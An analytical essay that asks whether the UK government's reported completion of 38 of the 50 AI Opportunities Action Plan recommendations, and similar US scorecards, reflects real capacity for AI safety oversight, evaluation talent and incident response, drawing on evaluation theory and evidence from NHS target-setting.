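# Counting completed recommendations as a measure of government AI readiness

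## What a completion count measures and what readiness means

In January 2026 the UK government announced that it had met 38 of the 50 recommendations in its national plan for artificial intelligence (AI), a completion rate of 76%. The figure comes from the one-year progress update to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). It is the number of recommendations marked complete divided by the number in the plan. Governments have good reason to like such figures, which are short, public and easy to compare from year to year.

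The link between the figure and readiness is less obvious. A government may be ready to host data centres or retrain its workforce and still have nobody to call when an AI system causes serious harm. Readiness for such harm depends on capacity, meaning what a government can do when it needs to, given its people, powers, money, access and practice. Three capacities matter most. Safety oversight is the ability to learn what an AI system or developer is doing, judge the risk and require a change. Evaluation talent means staff able to design, run and interpret tests of advanced AI models. Incident response is the ability to detect, report, contain and learn from harm, or near-harm, caused by an AI system. It is an open question whether a count like 38 of 50 tracks growth in these capacities.

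### How a plan becomes a list

Within days of winning the July 2024 election, UK ministers commissioned Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur and chair of a public research funder, to write a plan. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) was published on 13 January 2025 with 50 numbered recommendations. The official response, published the same day, gives a reply to each recommendation, with a delivery date and usually the department in charge. Ministers agreed to 47 of the 50, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*; they partly agreed to the other three or were already consulting on them. A new unit in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took on tracking the recommendations.

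The items differ greatly in what it takes to finish them. Item 2 is to expand the government's public AI computing resource at least twentyfold by 2030, a target and date that outsiders can check. Item 14 is to estimate the skills gap accurately, which one good study could do. Item 23 is to "continue to support and grow" the government's model-testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and has no finishing point. Each adds the same two percentage points to the total.

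In its replies, the UK government then changed the tasks. Item 7 was to identify at least five high-impact public datasets for AI researchers. The government replied that it would explore how to take the idea forward and publish further details by summer 2025. It gave the same reply, word for word, to items 8 to 12. In its replies to items 1, 3, 5 and 6, it promised material in a single document, a long-term strategy for computing power. Publishing that strategy could therefore fulfil its commitments on four items, and a single publication of further details could fulfil those on items 7 to 12.

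In its January 2026 update, the UK government wrote that it had "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions". That could mean it did what Clifford asked, or that it did what its own reply promised, and the update does not define "met" in a way that settles this. On datasets, the government went well beyond publishing details. It put over £100 million into a National Data Library and issued guidelines for making public datasets usable by AI. If "met" refers only to the promises in its reply, the count would have been the same without either.

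### Who marks an item, and with what label

A scorecard is a public page or report in which a government states the status of each recommendation, or the total completed. The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* reported that in the UK the departments do the work, the DSIT unit tracks it, and the prime minister's data science team built the public dashboard. Evaluators call this arrangement self-evaluation, which the OECD and Islamic Development Bank's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines as an evaluation by the people responsible for designing and delivering the thing under review.

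Self-evaluation has some value, because officials know their own files better than anyone and a list with owners affects behaviour. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) writes in *Implementation of Recommendations*, "Things get done when someone is responsible for doing them". Its auditors found that the recommendations staff carried out at the Australian pesticides regulator were the ones with a clear owner.

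The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) also found that the Department of Defence had counted three committee recommendations as fully implemented on the basis of the government's written response to Parliament. From the wording of the recommendations, the auditors concluded that all three called for action beyond that response. Across the whole sample, ANAO judged that Defence had fully or largely implemented 10 of 18 committee recommendations and 11 of 14 ANAO recommendations.

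Labels such as "fully or largely" complete create a second difficulty. Scorecards commonly sort items into met, partly met, in progress and not started, often without defining the boundaries between them. "In progress" can cover a first meeting or a project one week from launch. "Met" can mean that a minister announced something, that the Treasury funded it, that a new body exists, or that the body works. If a plan has 40 items, of which 18 are complete and another 12 substantially complete, the completion rate is 45% or 75%, depending on whether the substantially complete items count.

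The Open Government Partnership, an international body whose members publish action plans on transparency, uses more tightly defined labels and has its own reviewers assign the status of each commitment. Its template, the *IRM Results Report* (2024), gives them five labels: no evidence available, not started, limited, substantial and complete. "Limited" means progress on a few milestones that did little for the overall objective. "Complete" means only that all the planned activities took place, so reviewers score early results separately, from none through moderate to significant. In the template's sample figures, 10 of 14 commitments are complete or substantially complete and one has significant results.

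### The results chain

Evaluators explain the gap between finishing activities and getting results with a results chain, the causal sequence from inputs through activities, outputs and outcomes to impacts. OECD and IsDB place the main division in this chain between outputs and outcomes. Outputs are the products and services that the implementing team controls and can claim as its own, and outcomes are the effects of those outputs, often changes in what institutions can do.

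Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, divides outcomes more finely than the OECD. Its *Results-Based Management Tip Sheet 2.1* puts a change in capacity first, then a change in behaviour or practice, then a change in people's lives. The OECD wording allows new skills to count as an output, while the Canadian scheme places them a step later. The Canadian order is more useful for AI plans because it separates the thing delivered from what people can do with it. Many recommendations call for an artefact, meaning a document, announcement, fund or body that can be shown to exist whether or not it changes anything.

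AISI illustrates the chain. The input is the £240 million allocated to the institute at the 2025 Spending Review. The main activity is hiring, and the institute now has more than 100 researchers, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The output is tests of 30 frontier models, the most capable of their day. These figures come from the UK government.

The next link is capacity, meaning whether the institute can take a model it has never seen and find what is dangerous in it at short notice. None of the three figures measures this. The thirty tests might be deep investigations or light ones, and we can't tell from the total how many took place before the public could use the model. The total also has no baseline, although AISI was testing models before the plan existed, and Clifford credited it with the first pre-deployment evaluations by any such institute.

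The link after capacity is action on the findings, such as a developer repairing a weakness or delaying a release, or a minister intervening. This depends on people outside the institute, so AISI could do excellent work and still see no action. The last link, harm avoided, is the hardest to observe. A year without a disaster may reflect good oversight or luck, and nobody can rerun the year without the institute to find out.

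The government's update reports outputs but not whether any developer changed a model because of a test. AISI's findings may well have led to repairs, but a reader cannot learn that from the update or from the count. The reply to item 23 shows that a commitment can concern a much earlier step. In it, the UK government undertook to confirm the institute's funding, which it has done. It also undertook to consult on legislation for the most powerful models and stated its intention to make AISI a statutory body, but the update mentions neither.

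### Signs of the three capacities

Capacity is harder to see than an artefact, though it does leave traces that an outsider could check.

For safety oversight, the clearest sign of readiness is a legal power to demand access to a model or its developer's records, since a developer can withdraw access it grants voluntarily. Another is the share of major models that government testers examined before release. The share matters more than the total because 30 tests would cover most major models if companies released 35, but only 15% if they released 200. A third sign is a record of cases in which a finding changed or delayed a model. Finally, there should be a named official who can order a change, because testers who can only write to a company can't make it fix the problems they find.

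Staffing records give evidence of evaluation talent. The most useful figure is the number of posts filled against the number authorised. A body with 100 testers in 110 posts has a nearly full team, while one with 100 in 250 has a recruitment problem. Length of service also matters, since a body that loses its senior testers every year can keep its headcount but lose its skill. Pay matters too, and Clifford's item 36 recommends benchmarking pay for government AI roles at 75% or more of the private-sector rate, which gives some idea of how strong the competition for staff is. Staff also need to be able to build new tests when the old ones stop being informative. Headcount is weak evidence of that ability, so somebody would have to look at their work.

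Incident response is the easiest of the three to fake on paper and probably the easiest to check in practice. A reviewer can check whether a duty officer answers at three in the morning on a public holiday, whether there is a written plan, when the people named in it last rehearsed it, and how many hours passed between an incident and the responsible officials hearing of it. Notification times exist only for incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so a government that hears of very few incidents can have an excellent average. The best sign that officials are learning from incidents is a published review after each serious case, with a later check that the fixes were made.

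### What the count can and cannot track

Most national AI plans aim mainly at growth and adoption. The web page introducing the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* says its recommendations are meant to grow the country's AI sector, drive adoption across the economy, and improve products and services. Safety has a small place in the plan. Of the eight items in the chapter on regulation, safety and assurance, one concerns copyright rules for data mining and three are about getting regulators to support innovation.

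On a generous reading, five of the 50 recommendations bear on the three capacities. Item 23 is about AISI, item 25 is about funding for regulators' AI skills, item 29 is about tools for checking AI systems, and items 20 and 36 are about recruiting AI experts. None of the 50 calls for an incident-reporting system, a duty desk or an exercise. A government could therefore complete 90% of the recommendations without completing any of these five. The headline figure would be 76% whether all five were among the 38 finished items or the 12 unfinished ones. The overall figure can also hide uneven progress within the plan's own terms. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation.

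The completion rate may be a fair measure of how much of its plan a government carried out. Growth is a legitimate aim, and a government that did most of what it set out to do deserves credit. But the rate is a poor direct measure of oversight, talent and response, because few of the recommendations it counts concern them.

A completion count could still be a useful indirect sign of readiness. Governments that finish their lists may be more competent in general, and so may also hire good testers and rehearse their emergency plans. The count would then track capacity without measuring it directly. Only evidence can show whether it does, and each available kind of evidence has its own flaws.

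Theory can explain how a completion rate might rise without any gain in capacity, but not how often this happens. The people who write a government's own scorecard have inside knowledge but also an interest in the result. Outsiders who independently recount the same recommendations rely on public evidence, so they can miss work that was not made public, and they may want to argue a particular case. Auditors can read the government's files, but their reviews mostly cover subjects other than AI, and when they close a recommendation they are judging paperwork as much as effects.

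Staffing and budget data come closest to hard numbers, but they describe the early links of the chain and go out of date quickly in a field where people change jobs often. Real incidents test the capacities directly, but they are few and unusual, and a good outcome may be due more to luck than to preparation. International readiness indices cover many countries, which makes it possible to examine their predictive validity, or how well a score forecasts the performance it is meant to represent. But an index built largely from artefacts, such as published national strategies, repeats the problem of the completion count on a larger scale.

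## Theory: how a completion rate can rise while capacity stands still

A government can raise its completion rate for years without getting any better at testing AI models or handling incidents. Five mechanisms can produce this result even when officials are honest, and pressure to show a good number strengthens these mechanisms.

### The capacity was never on the list

The UK plan has no recommendation on reporting incidents or rehearsing for them, so ministers could complete all 50 without improving incident response.

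Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe the same problem in the English National Health Service (NHS). From 2001 the health department reduced about 50 kinds of target to a single published star rating for each hospital trust and other NHS body. Bevan and Hood argue that such a rating depends on synecdoche, taking a part to stand for the whole. The rating covers only what has been measured, so anyone who relies on it assumes that the rest doesn't matter.

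Managers at one large hospital met the waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and that figure is probably too low. Improving the capacities on a list can likewise make unlisted ones worse. For example, if the few officials who understand AI spend the year completing recommendations, they have less time to write an incident plan that is not on the list.

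### An artefact is enough to close the item

When a recommendation calls for an artefact, officials can complete it by producing one. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) calls it "isomorphic mimicry" when a state copies the form of working institutions without their function. After violent unrest in the Solomon Islands in the early 2000s, an international mission built a modern courthouse and jail for millions of dollars. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. Mozambique rewrote its public finance laws and installed a new information system. On a standard international assessment, it averaged a B on indicators of formal change and a C on indicators of actual practice.

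Their third case, from India, covers a longer period. In 1996 researchers surveying rural schools found 48% of teachers absent. The government responded in 2001 with a national programme that paid for buildings, hiring and training, and enrolment rose. When the researchers went back in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was still 48%.

Pritchett and colleagues explain the habit by how organisations earn legitimacy, which they can do by getting results or by resembling organisations that other people admire. Resemblance is easier where results are hard to see. That describes AI safety fairly well, since few outsiders can tell a good model-testing institute from a poor one, while anyone can see whether a country has one. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock point out in *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)* that getting credit for an organisation's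 form can then weaken the push to make it work.

These cases come from countries with weak administrations, often under pressure from donors, and the UK or Canada can do far more with a new institution than the Solomon Islands could. But richer countries show a milder version of the problem. *Seeking public feedback on the Open Government Partnership results* (Booth, 2022) gives draft findings from Keitha Booth's review of New Zealand's third open-government plan for the Open Government Partnership, which reported major progress on one commitment and little or none on the other eleven. The partnership's *Vital Signs* (2021) reports that few commitments in any member country show outstanding early results. Li (2026), in *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, makes a similar complaint about the UK's AI dashboard, which in Li's view covers money allocated, programmes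 launched and reports published. Li is concerned with economic growth and offers more argument than data.

Still, a government often has to create a formal body or law before it can build capacity. The UK could not test models until it had set up a body to do it, and a legal power to demand access has to be written into a statute before anyone can use it. These steps are real progress, but it is a mistake to record them as the end of the job.

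### Every item counts the same

Suppose a plan has n items, of which k concern safety, and the government has finished m of them. That leaves n − m unfinished. In the worst case every unfinished item is a safety item, so the number of safety items done is at least

max(0, k − (n − m)).

In the UK's case, n is 50, m is 38 and k, on a generous count, is 5. Twelve items are unfinished, and 5 − 12 is negative, so the guaranteed minimum number of completed safety items is zero. It stays at zero until the government has finished 46 items, when only four remain and at least one of the five safety items must be done. At 48 the minimum is three. With 38 of 50 items finished, a plan would need 13 safety items to guarantee that at least one was done.

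The formula gives a worst case, which would be very unlikely if officials finished items in random order. After 38 items, they would on average have done 3.8 of the five safety items, and the chance of having done none would be about 1 in 2,700. So the bound matters only if there is a reason for safety items to come late.

Weighting the items is an obvious remedy. The Open Government Partnership (2019) let its reviewers star commitments that were specific enough to measure, clearly relevant, at least moderately important and substantially complete. In most countries about a quarter of commitments earned a star. But somebody has to decide what counts as important, and a government that chose its own weights could choose ones that raised its score. Equal weights ignore differences in importance, but they are hard to manipulate.

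### Officials do the easy items first

Most managers start with what they can finish quickly. This is often good practice, because early results keep ministers interested and free people for harder work, but it makes the completion rate misleading. Suppose that 38 of 50 recommendations take a month's work each and the other 12 take a year each. When the 38 are done, the completion rate is 76%, yet the government has done only 38 of 182 months' work, or 21%. If the 38 were finished in the first year, a reader would expect the last 12 to take less than four months, but the same staff would need almost four years.

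Safety items are probably among the slower ones to complete. A law giving testers access to models has to pass Parliament, and hiring experienced testers takes longer than publishing a study of the skills gap. Lewis Silkin noted the UK's slower progress on regulation, which fits this pattern, but with so few items the gap could also be due to chance.

### A completed item stops working

A scorecard shows that something happened once, but capacity needs constant upkeep. A government can train 20 model testers, mark the recommendation complete, and lose half the testers to AI companies the following year. A council can stop meeting, as one at the Pentagon did. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, has described a similar problem in delivery units, the small central teams that track progress on a leader's priorities, where high turnover forced staff to keep rebuilding critical relationships.

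Overload can do similar damage. Pritchett and colleagues use the term "premature load bearing" for giving a young organisation tasks it cannot yet handle. A plan that gives a new institute several more duties every year could have this effect, while each added duty would raise the number of completed recommendations.

If one in ten finished items lapses each year, a government with 38 working items loses about four. If it also finishes four new ones a year, it will report 50 out of 50 after three years, while the number that work will still be about 38. The one-in-ten rate is only an illustration, but any steady loss has the same effect unless somebody reopens lapsed items.

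### Average or weakest link

A completion rate is an average in which each item scores one or zero, and in an average, strength in one area can offset weakness in another. A government that scores 90 out of 100 for safety oversight, 80 for evaluation talent and 10 for incident response has the same average, 60, as a government that scores 60 for all three. On a weakest-link measure, which uses only the lowest of the three scores, the first government scores 10 and the second 60.

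The weakest link is the better measure when success depends on every part. In a serious incident, someone has to take the report, testers have to work out what the model did, and an official has to be able to order a change. If any of these is missing, the response fails. An average is better when strengths can replace one another, as they often can in a plan for growth. A country short of computing power, for example, may make up for it with good data and skilled workers.

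AI safety lies between the two, though nearer to the weakest link. Thorough testing before release prevents some incidents, which makes up for part of a poor response. A minimum also has a practical flaw, because one bad measurement can decide the whole score. Publishing the three capacities separately avoids most of the difficulty. The English star ratings show what a combined score can hide. Bevan and Hood note that a trust with the top rating of three stars could contain a scandalously poor clinical service, and a trust with no stars could contain an excellent one. Compilers of pandemic preparedness scores also had to choose how to combine their indicators.

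### When officials aim at the number

So far nobody has tried to improve the completion rate for its own sake. The best-known warning about what happens when people do is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks looked for the measure of the money supply that had moved most closely with national income, and began to use it to guide policy. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the central bank had chosen. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart (2018) recalls remarking at a 1975 conference in Sydney that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant the remark half as a joke and based it on limited observation.

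Goodhart's law strictly concerns a relationship that held before anyone used it for control. Nobody has shown that completing AI plans was ever associated with better safety oversight, so there may be no relationship to break down. Goodhart also remarked that people who set a target want to claim success, and so may tolerate manipulation by those they supervise. This applies more directly, because a government that accepts a plan, carries it out and then assesses its own progress has a motive to claim success at every stage.

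In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a broader law: the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. When American police were judged by the share of crimes they solved, officers put off recording complaints until they had solved them. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to other burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed. When employment offices rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest cases.

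Campbell admitted that most of this evidence was anecdotal. He also thought Chicago's census figures were more trustworthy than its voting figures because much less money and power depended on the census, even though officials guarded the votes far more carefully. If he was right, completion counts for AI plans may be fairly trustworthy at present, because a minister who misses an item seems to risk little more than a bad headline.

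The English health targets carried much higher stakes, since managers could lose their jobs over them. One target was for ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" slower times to bring them under the limit. In 2004–05 hospitals reported dealing with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been dealt with in that time. In 2002 auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

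No one audited the figures systematically. Bevan and Hood conclude that when ministers saw a target reported as met, they could not tell whether all was well, unmeasured work had suffered, staff had met the target without achieving its purpose, or someone had altered the data.

### The case for counting

The best evidence for counting also comes from these targets. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were using the service. For planned treatment, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt the targets. The targets cut the mean wait by 13 days and the longest waits by considerably more.

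Propper and colleagues also looked for the damage critics expected. Emergency care did not shrink, and they found no evidence that the quality of care had fallen. Some hospitals took patients off their lists, temporarily or permanently, though apparently without harming them. In a companion paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) found that the share of people facing long waits fell relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data. So English hospitals improved considerably, even though they also manipulated some of the figures.

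Central tracking has had successes outside hospitals too. Tony Blair set up the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit in 2001, and its staff relentlessly followed a small number of priorities. Conway and Howes, writing for the Institute for Government, report that departments met targets in education, transport, health care and home affairs. The Institute has also asked why so many delivery units around the world are closing or struggling. Its recommendations include strong political backing, a tightly defined remit and regular reviews of the unit's effectiveness. Tracking 50 recommendations is a much looser job than Blair's unit had.

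Lists also fix responsibility, which the Australian auditors found to matter at the pesticides regulator. They make delay visible, because an item with a due date is plainly late once that date has passed. They cost little, and a journalist or an opposition politician can check at least some of the entries. A government without a list can claim progress in terms too vague for anyone to dispute. Bevan and Hood borrow the phrase "tin openers rather than dials" for indicators of this kind. A completion rate measures capacity poorly, but it gives people a good reason to examine the records and ask questions.

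Counting can create extra work for the people who supply the information. Muralidharan and Singh (2020), in *Improving Public Sector Management at Scale*, studied a school-management programme that Indian officials considered a success and extended to more than 600,000 schools. The programme did not improve pupils' learning in the state studied, and according to frontline officials, its main effect was more reporting and paperwork.

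The English hospital targets measured how long patients waited, which patients experienced directly, whereas most items in an AI plan record something the government did. The hospital evidence therefore gives much more support to a scorecard that tracks, for example, the share of major models tested before release than to a count of completed recommendations.

Consequences for missing a target seem to matter as well. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming & Shaming*, treated England and Wales as a natural experiment, because after 2001 they differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that missed their targets. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for planned treatment, compared with 16% of those on the list in Wales. Governments therefore face an awkward choice, since the sanctions that make managers take a target seriously also give them a reason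 to cheat.

### What would settle the question

If completion tracks capacity, governments with high rates should do better on a test they could not prepare for, such as an unannounced incident exercise or a request to examine an unfamiliar model within a week. If the five mechanisms dominate, the rate should be a poor predictor of who does well, at least among countries of similar wealth and size. A comparison like the one between England and Scotland would be a stronger test. Researchers would measure the three capacities in two similar governments before and after one of them began publishing a scorecard.

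An inspector could also test a single plan by drawing ten completed items at random, a year after officials closed them, and checking whether each still works. If nine do, decay and empty artefacts are minor problems, and sceptics should say so. If only four do, the UK's 38 completed items would amount to about 15 working ones. The inspector should also ask the people the items were meant to help, given how far patients and hospitals disagreed about waiting times. Officials must not know in advance which items will be drawn, or they will repair those ten. Because ten is a small sample, the inspector would need to repeat the draw every year before relying on the result.

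## Governments' own scorecards

Most of what the public knows about completed AI recommendations comes from the governments that completed them. The UK is a good starting point because its government published Matt Clifford's recommendations, a reply to each one and, a year later, a count of those it said were complete. Readers can compare what he asked for with what the government promised and reported.

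### What the 50 recommendations are about

The table below groups the recommendations by the subject headings in the UK government's plan and marks those that relate to safety oversight, evaluation talent or incident response.

| Subject | Items | Number | Bearing on the three capacities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and data centres | 1–6 | 6 | None |
| Data | 7–13 | 7 | None |
| Skills and talent | 14–22 | 9 | Item 20 |
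| Regulation, safety and assurance | 23–30 | 8 | Items 23, 25 and 29 |
| AI in public services | 31–42 | 12 | Item 36 |
| Government working with AI suppliers | 43–46 | 4 | None |
| Adoption by private firms | 47–49 | 3 | None |
| Homegrown AI companies | 50 | 1 | None |

Three items bear on safety oversight (23, 25 and 29), three on evaluation talent (20, 23 and 36) and none on incident response.

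The figure for talent is generous. Clifford put item 36, on hiring outside AI experts, in a group about piloting AI in public services, so those experts would more likely build tools for departments than test frontier models. Item 20, on headhunting elite researchers, is more relevant because Clifford named AISI as one place they might work.

### What ministers agreed to

In July 2025 a technology minister told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025), that the government had accepted all 50 recommendations. In its replies to the individual recommendations, however, the government only partly agreed to item 13, on a licensed set of British media for training AI, and item 21, on visas for graduates of top universities. It neither accepted nor rejected item 24, on reforming the copyright rules for data mining, but noted that it had launched a consultation.

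Ministers weakened some of the recommendations they agreed to. Clifford wanted the government to require all regulators to publish an annual account of how they had enabled AI innovation, but ministers promised to request one from regulators with significant AI activities. He also wanted a centrally funded service to spread successful pilots across the public sector, and ministers promised to "scope the development" of one. Item 43 was to buy AI "smartly", and the full reply was that DSIT would do so, a claim that outsiders could not disprove.

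The delivery dates are just as uneven. For 20 of the 50 items, the UK government promised only an update or further details by the date given. Another eight had dates after January 2026, from spring 2026 for the headhunting service to the 2030–31 financial year for the twentyfold increase in computing power.

If those eight items were not yet due, the government had 42 due items and could have completed up to 38 of them, or 90%. If it finished some of the eight early, it completed fewer of the 42. At least four of the 12 unfinished items were overdue, since only eight had later dates. The 76% completion rate may therefore understate the government's punctuality, possibly by a lot.

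### What the January 2026 report counted

The UK government did not make clear whether "met" referred to Clifford's requests or to its own replies, and the report's wording supports both readings. The introduction refers to the government's commitments, but the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote in a foreword that the government had "met 38 of the 50 actions". The report does not list the 38 and directs readers to the dashboard for the status of each item.

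Officials seem to have marked item 24, on reforming the data-mining rules, against Clifford's recommendation rather than the government's reply to it. The government had promised only a consultation, which it launched before the plan came out, so officials marking against the reply could have called the item met from the start. But according to CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a law firm's summary, the dashboard showed that work on the reform had yet to begin. One item cannot establish how officials marked the other 49, but it is evidence against the suspicion that they always chose the easier test.

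### Was only half of the regulation chapter met?

Lewis Silkin found from the dashboard that the government had met only half of its regulation items. *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026), by the regulatory news service MLex, also described the regulatory tasks as only partly done. A separate MLex article reported that this part of the plan had made the least progress.

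Readers can guess from the progress report which four of the eight items were unfinished. Item 24 is one, and item 27, on regulatory sandboxes where firms can try out products under supervision, is another, because Lewis Silkin noted that the government was still working with regulators on them. On item 28, the annual accounts, the government wrote that regulators "will publish a plan" and begin reporting. On item 29, it wrote that an £11 million fund for new ways of checking AI systems would open for applications in spring 2026, which was also the item's delivery date. That would leave items 23, 25, 26 and 30 as completed.

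If the guess is right, the government completed 34 of the 42 items outside the chapter, or 81%, and 50% of those inside it. If the 12 unfinished items were spread at random across the plan, four or more would land in this chapter about 8% of the time, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. Two of the chapter's four unfinished items, 28 and 29, also needed other people to act before they could be finished, and officials had not expected to finish item 29 by January.

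Lewis Silkin also said that stronger AI legislation had not been among the previous year's commitments. Such legislation was not one of the 50 recommendations, but the government had promised to consult on a law in its reply to item 23, on supporting AISI, where the promise was easy to miss. If officials marked item 23 as met because AISI was funded, the promise to consult, the most important safety commitment in the response, had no effect on the count.

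### What the government delivered

Four examples show how different the results behind the total can be, though the report does not tie them to item numbers.

The UK government's most tangible example of progress on its AI plan is the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which opened in July 2025. The government presented it as progress towards the twentyfold expansion in item 2. Figures published beside the government's dashboard put public AI computing capacity at 2 exaflops in 2024 and 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) The target is exactly 20 times the 2025 figure, so Isambard-AI seems to be part of the starting point, with nearly all of the expansion still to come. The machine would probably have opened without the plan, since ministers had already said in January 2025 that researchers would soon be able to use it.

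Item 4 was AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get faster planning approval and better access to power. The government designated five and credited them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. The law firm Osborne Clarke's bulletin, *Regulatory Outlook*, lists the designations among the commitments delivered. But designation is an early step, and in the same report the government listed "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery" as work still to do.

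The headhunting service is the best example of an item that built capacity. Clifford had asked for an in-house team as good as those of top AI firms, and ministers promised only to consider how to achieve this by spring 2026. By January they had a team with recruiters from companies such as Google DeepMind, and they credited it with building up AISI's technical staff. AISI was already hiring before the plan existed, so the team was not responsible for all the growth. Still, the government did much more than it had promised, and AISI ended up with more people able to test models.

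Help for regulators is harder to judge. The government reported a £3.6 million fund to develop regulators' AI skills and £8.9 million for a fund supporting innovation. *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer (Narayan, 2026), says that Kendall wrote to 19 regulators on 28 January 2026, the day before the government published the scorecard, asking each for a plan to enable safe AI innovation. Split evenly among those 19, the skills fund would come to about £190,000 each, enough for a few specialists for a year. The letters may also have completed item 26, on guidance to regulators. They are a sensible first step, but no regulator could have done much in response by the time officials published the count.

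A third of chest X-rays in the NHS now have AI assistance, an achievement that reviewers singled out and Lewis Silkin called amazing. The money came from the AI Diagnostic Fund, which predates the plan. Clifford cited it there as a successful scheme. The result is good for patients, and the government has reason to be proud of it, but it is weak evidence of what the 50 recommendations added.

### Reactions

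Lewis Silkin graded the government "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus", which is what 76% would earn in many schools. The grade might have been higher if it had allowed for the eight recommendations that were not yet due.

Complaints about substance began before the count appeared. In *'Ambition and delivery are not aligned'* (2026), a newspaper article marking the plan's first anniversary, City AM reported that Britain's top AI firms had raised over £20 billion of private capital and asked whether the country's "plumbing" was keeping up.

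Li objects that dashboards record money and programmes instead of results. In Li's account, British firms hold back from AI mainly because the rules are ambiguous, liability is unclear and methods of checking AI systems are weak, so the government's emphasis on training is misplaced. If Li is right, the unfinished items on regulation and assurance are worth far more to growth than the same number of finished items on skills, and a count that weights them equally would mislead people who care only about the economy. Li offers no data showing that regulation holds firms back more than skills do, so the argument is plausible but unproven.

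In the report, officials gave three examples of remaining work: building out the Growth Zones, getting the new Sovereign AI Unit (which invests in British AI companies) running, and spreading public-service AI tools nationwide. None of these concerns safety, and neither do the headline figures that the government published with the dashboard, which include the number of British start-ups worth over $1 billion and the time an AI tool takes to read a planning document. The report mentions that AISI tested 30 models, but the headline figures do not include this.

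An MP asked how many AI tools central government was using. The minister replied in February 2026 that no single mandatory system counted them all, though work under the plan was improving reporting (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). The government could therefore state how many recommendations it had met, but not how many AI systems its own departments were running. The number of systems is more useful for safety oversight, since officials cannot check or switch off a system they don't know about.

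### After the change of prime minister

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT in his first week. According to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026), the aim was to spread science and technology policy across government. The business department took over AI adoption, and the culture department took over the government's AI incubator. AISI moved to a new central department, the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses a new AI Taskforce.

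DSIT had been the main owner of the plan, named by ministers in 45 of their 50 replies, and it housed the unit that tracked progress. The reorganisation left the list with several owners, and for some items it is hard to tell who they are. The taskforce leads on AI adoption across the public sector, for example, while the incubator that builds many of the tools reports to the culture department. Ball could not tell how much of this the AI minister would oversee from day to day. Some completed items may not last. Item 31 was to appoint an AI lead for each of Starmer's five "missions", and those posts make sense only if Burnham keeps the missions.

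The change may improve safety. Ball recalls that the Government Digital Service did well in its early years because it had the Cabinet Office's backing and could push reluctant departments to comply. AISI is now in a similar position. Its minister attends Cabinet and its department serves the prime minister, so it is better placed to get a warning acted on, even though the move completed no item on the list.

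The UK government published the dashboard on 29 January 2026 and had recorded no updates by the end of February. The new administration has talked about AI in other terms. *AI to power change at the heart of government* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which launched the taskforce, does not mention the 50 recommendations or the 38. The OECD's online catalogue of AI policies lists the UK government's plan as active and DSIT as the department responsible. That entry is dated 30 July, more than a week after the announcement that DSIT would be abolished.

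Item 48 on Clifford's list was to appoint AI champions for key industries and have them write adoption plans. The government had appointed eight by January. Their plans came out in June as the Cabinet Office's *AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026), a collection officials last updated in November. If the item already counted as met in January, it was closed before the plans, the more useful half of the work, were published.

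In October the government promised AISI a further £120 million, half as much again as its 2025 allocation, outside the plan's list of recommendations (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). This could be the largest gain in safety capacity since the plan began. If item 23 was already among the 38 counted as complete, the completion rate would stay at 76% however well AISI spends the money, and it would have stayed there even if the Treasury had cut AISI's budget.

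### The White House's perfect score

The United States reported a higher completion rate than the UK, using a different method. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 that gave federal agencies tasks with deadlines, most of them set as a number of days from signing. The White House announced in January 2024 that agencies had completed all the 90-day actions, and it made the same announcement for the 180-day actions in April and the 270-day actions in July. On the order's first anniversary, it said agencies had completed on schedule every action due by then, more than 100 in all.

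The agencies judged their own work, as in the UK, and reported the results to the White House. A deadline is a better test than "met" because it leaves less room for argument about when a task was due. But it doesn't define what counts as completing the task, so a thin report can meet a deadline as easily as a good one. A perfect score also doesn't show which tasks were hard, whereas the UK's 12 unfinished items at least indicate where the difficulties were.

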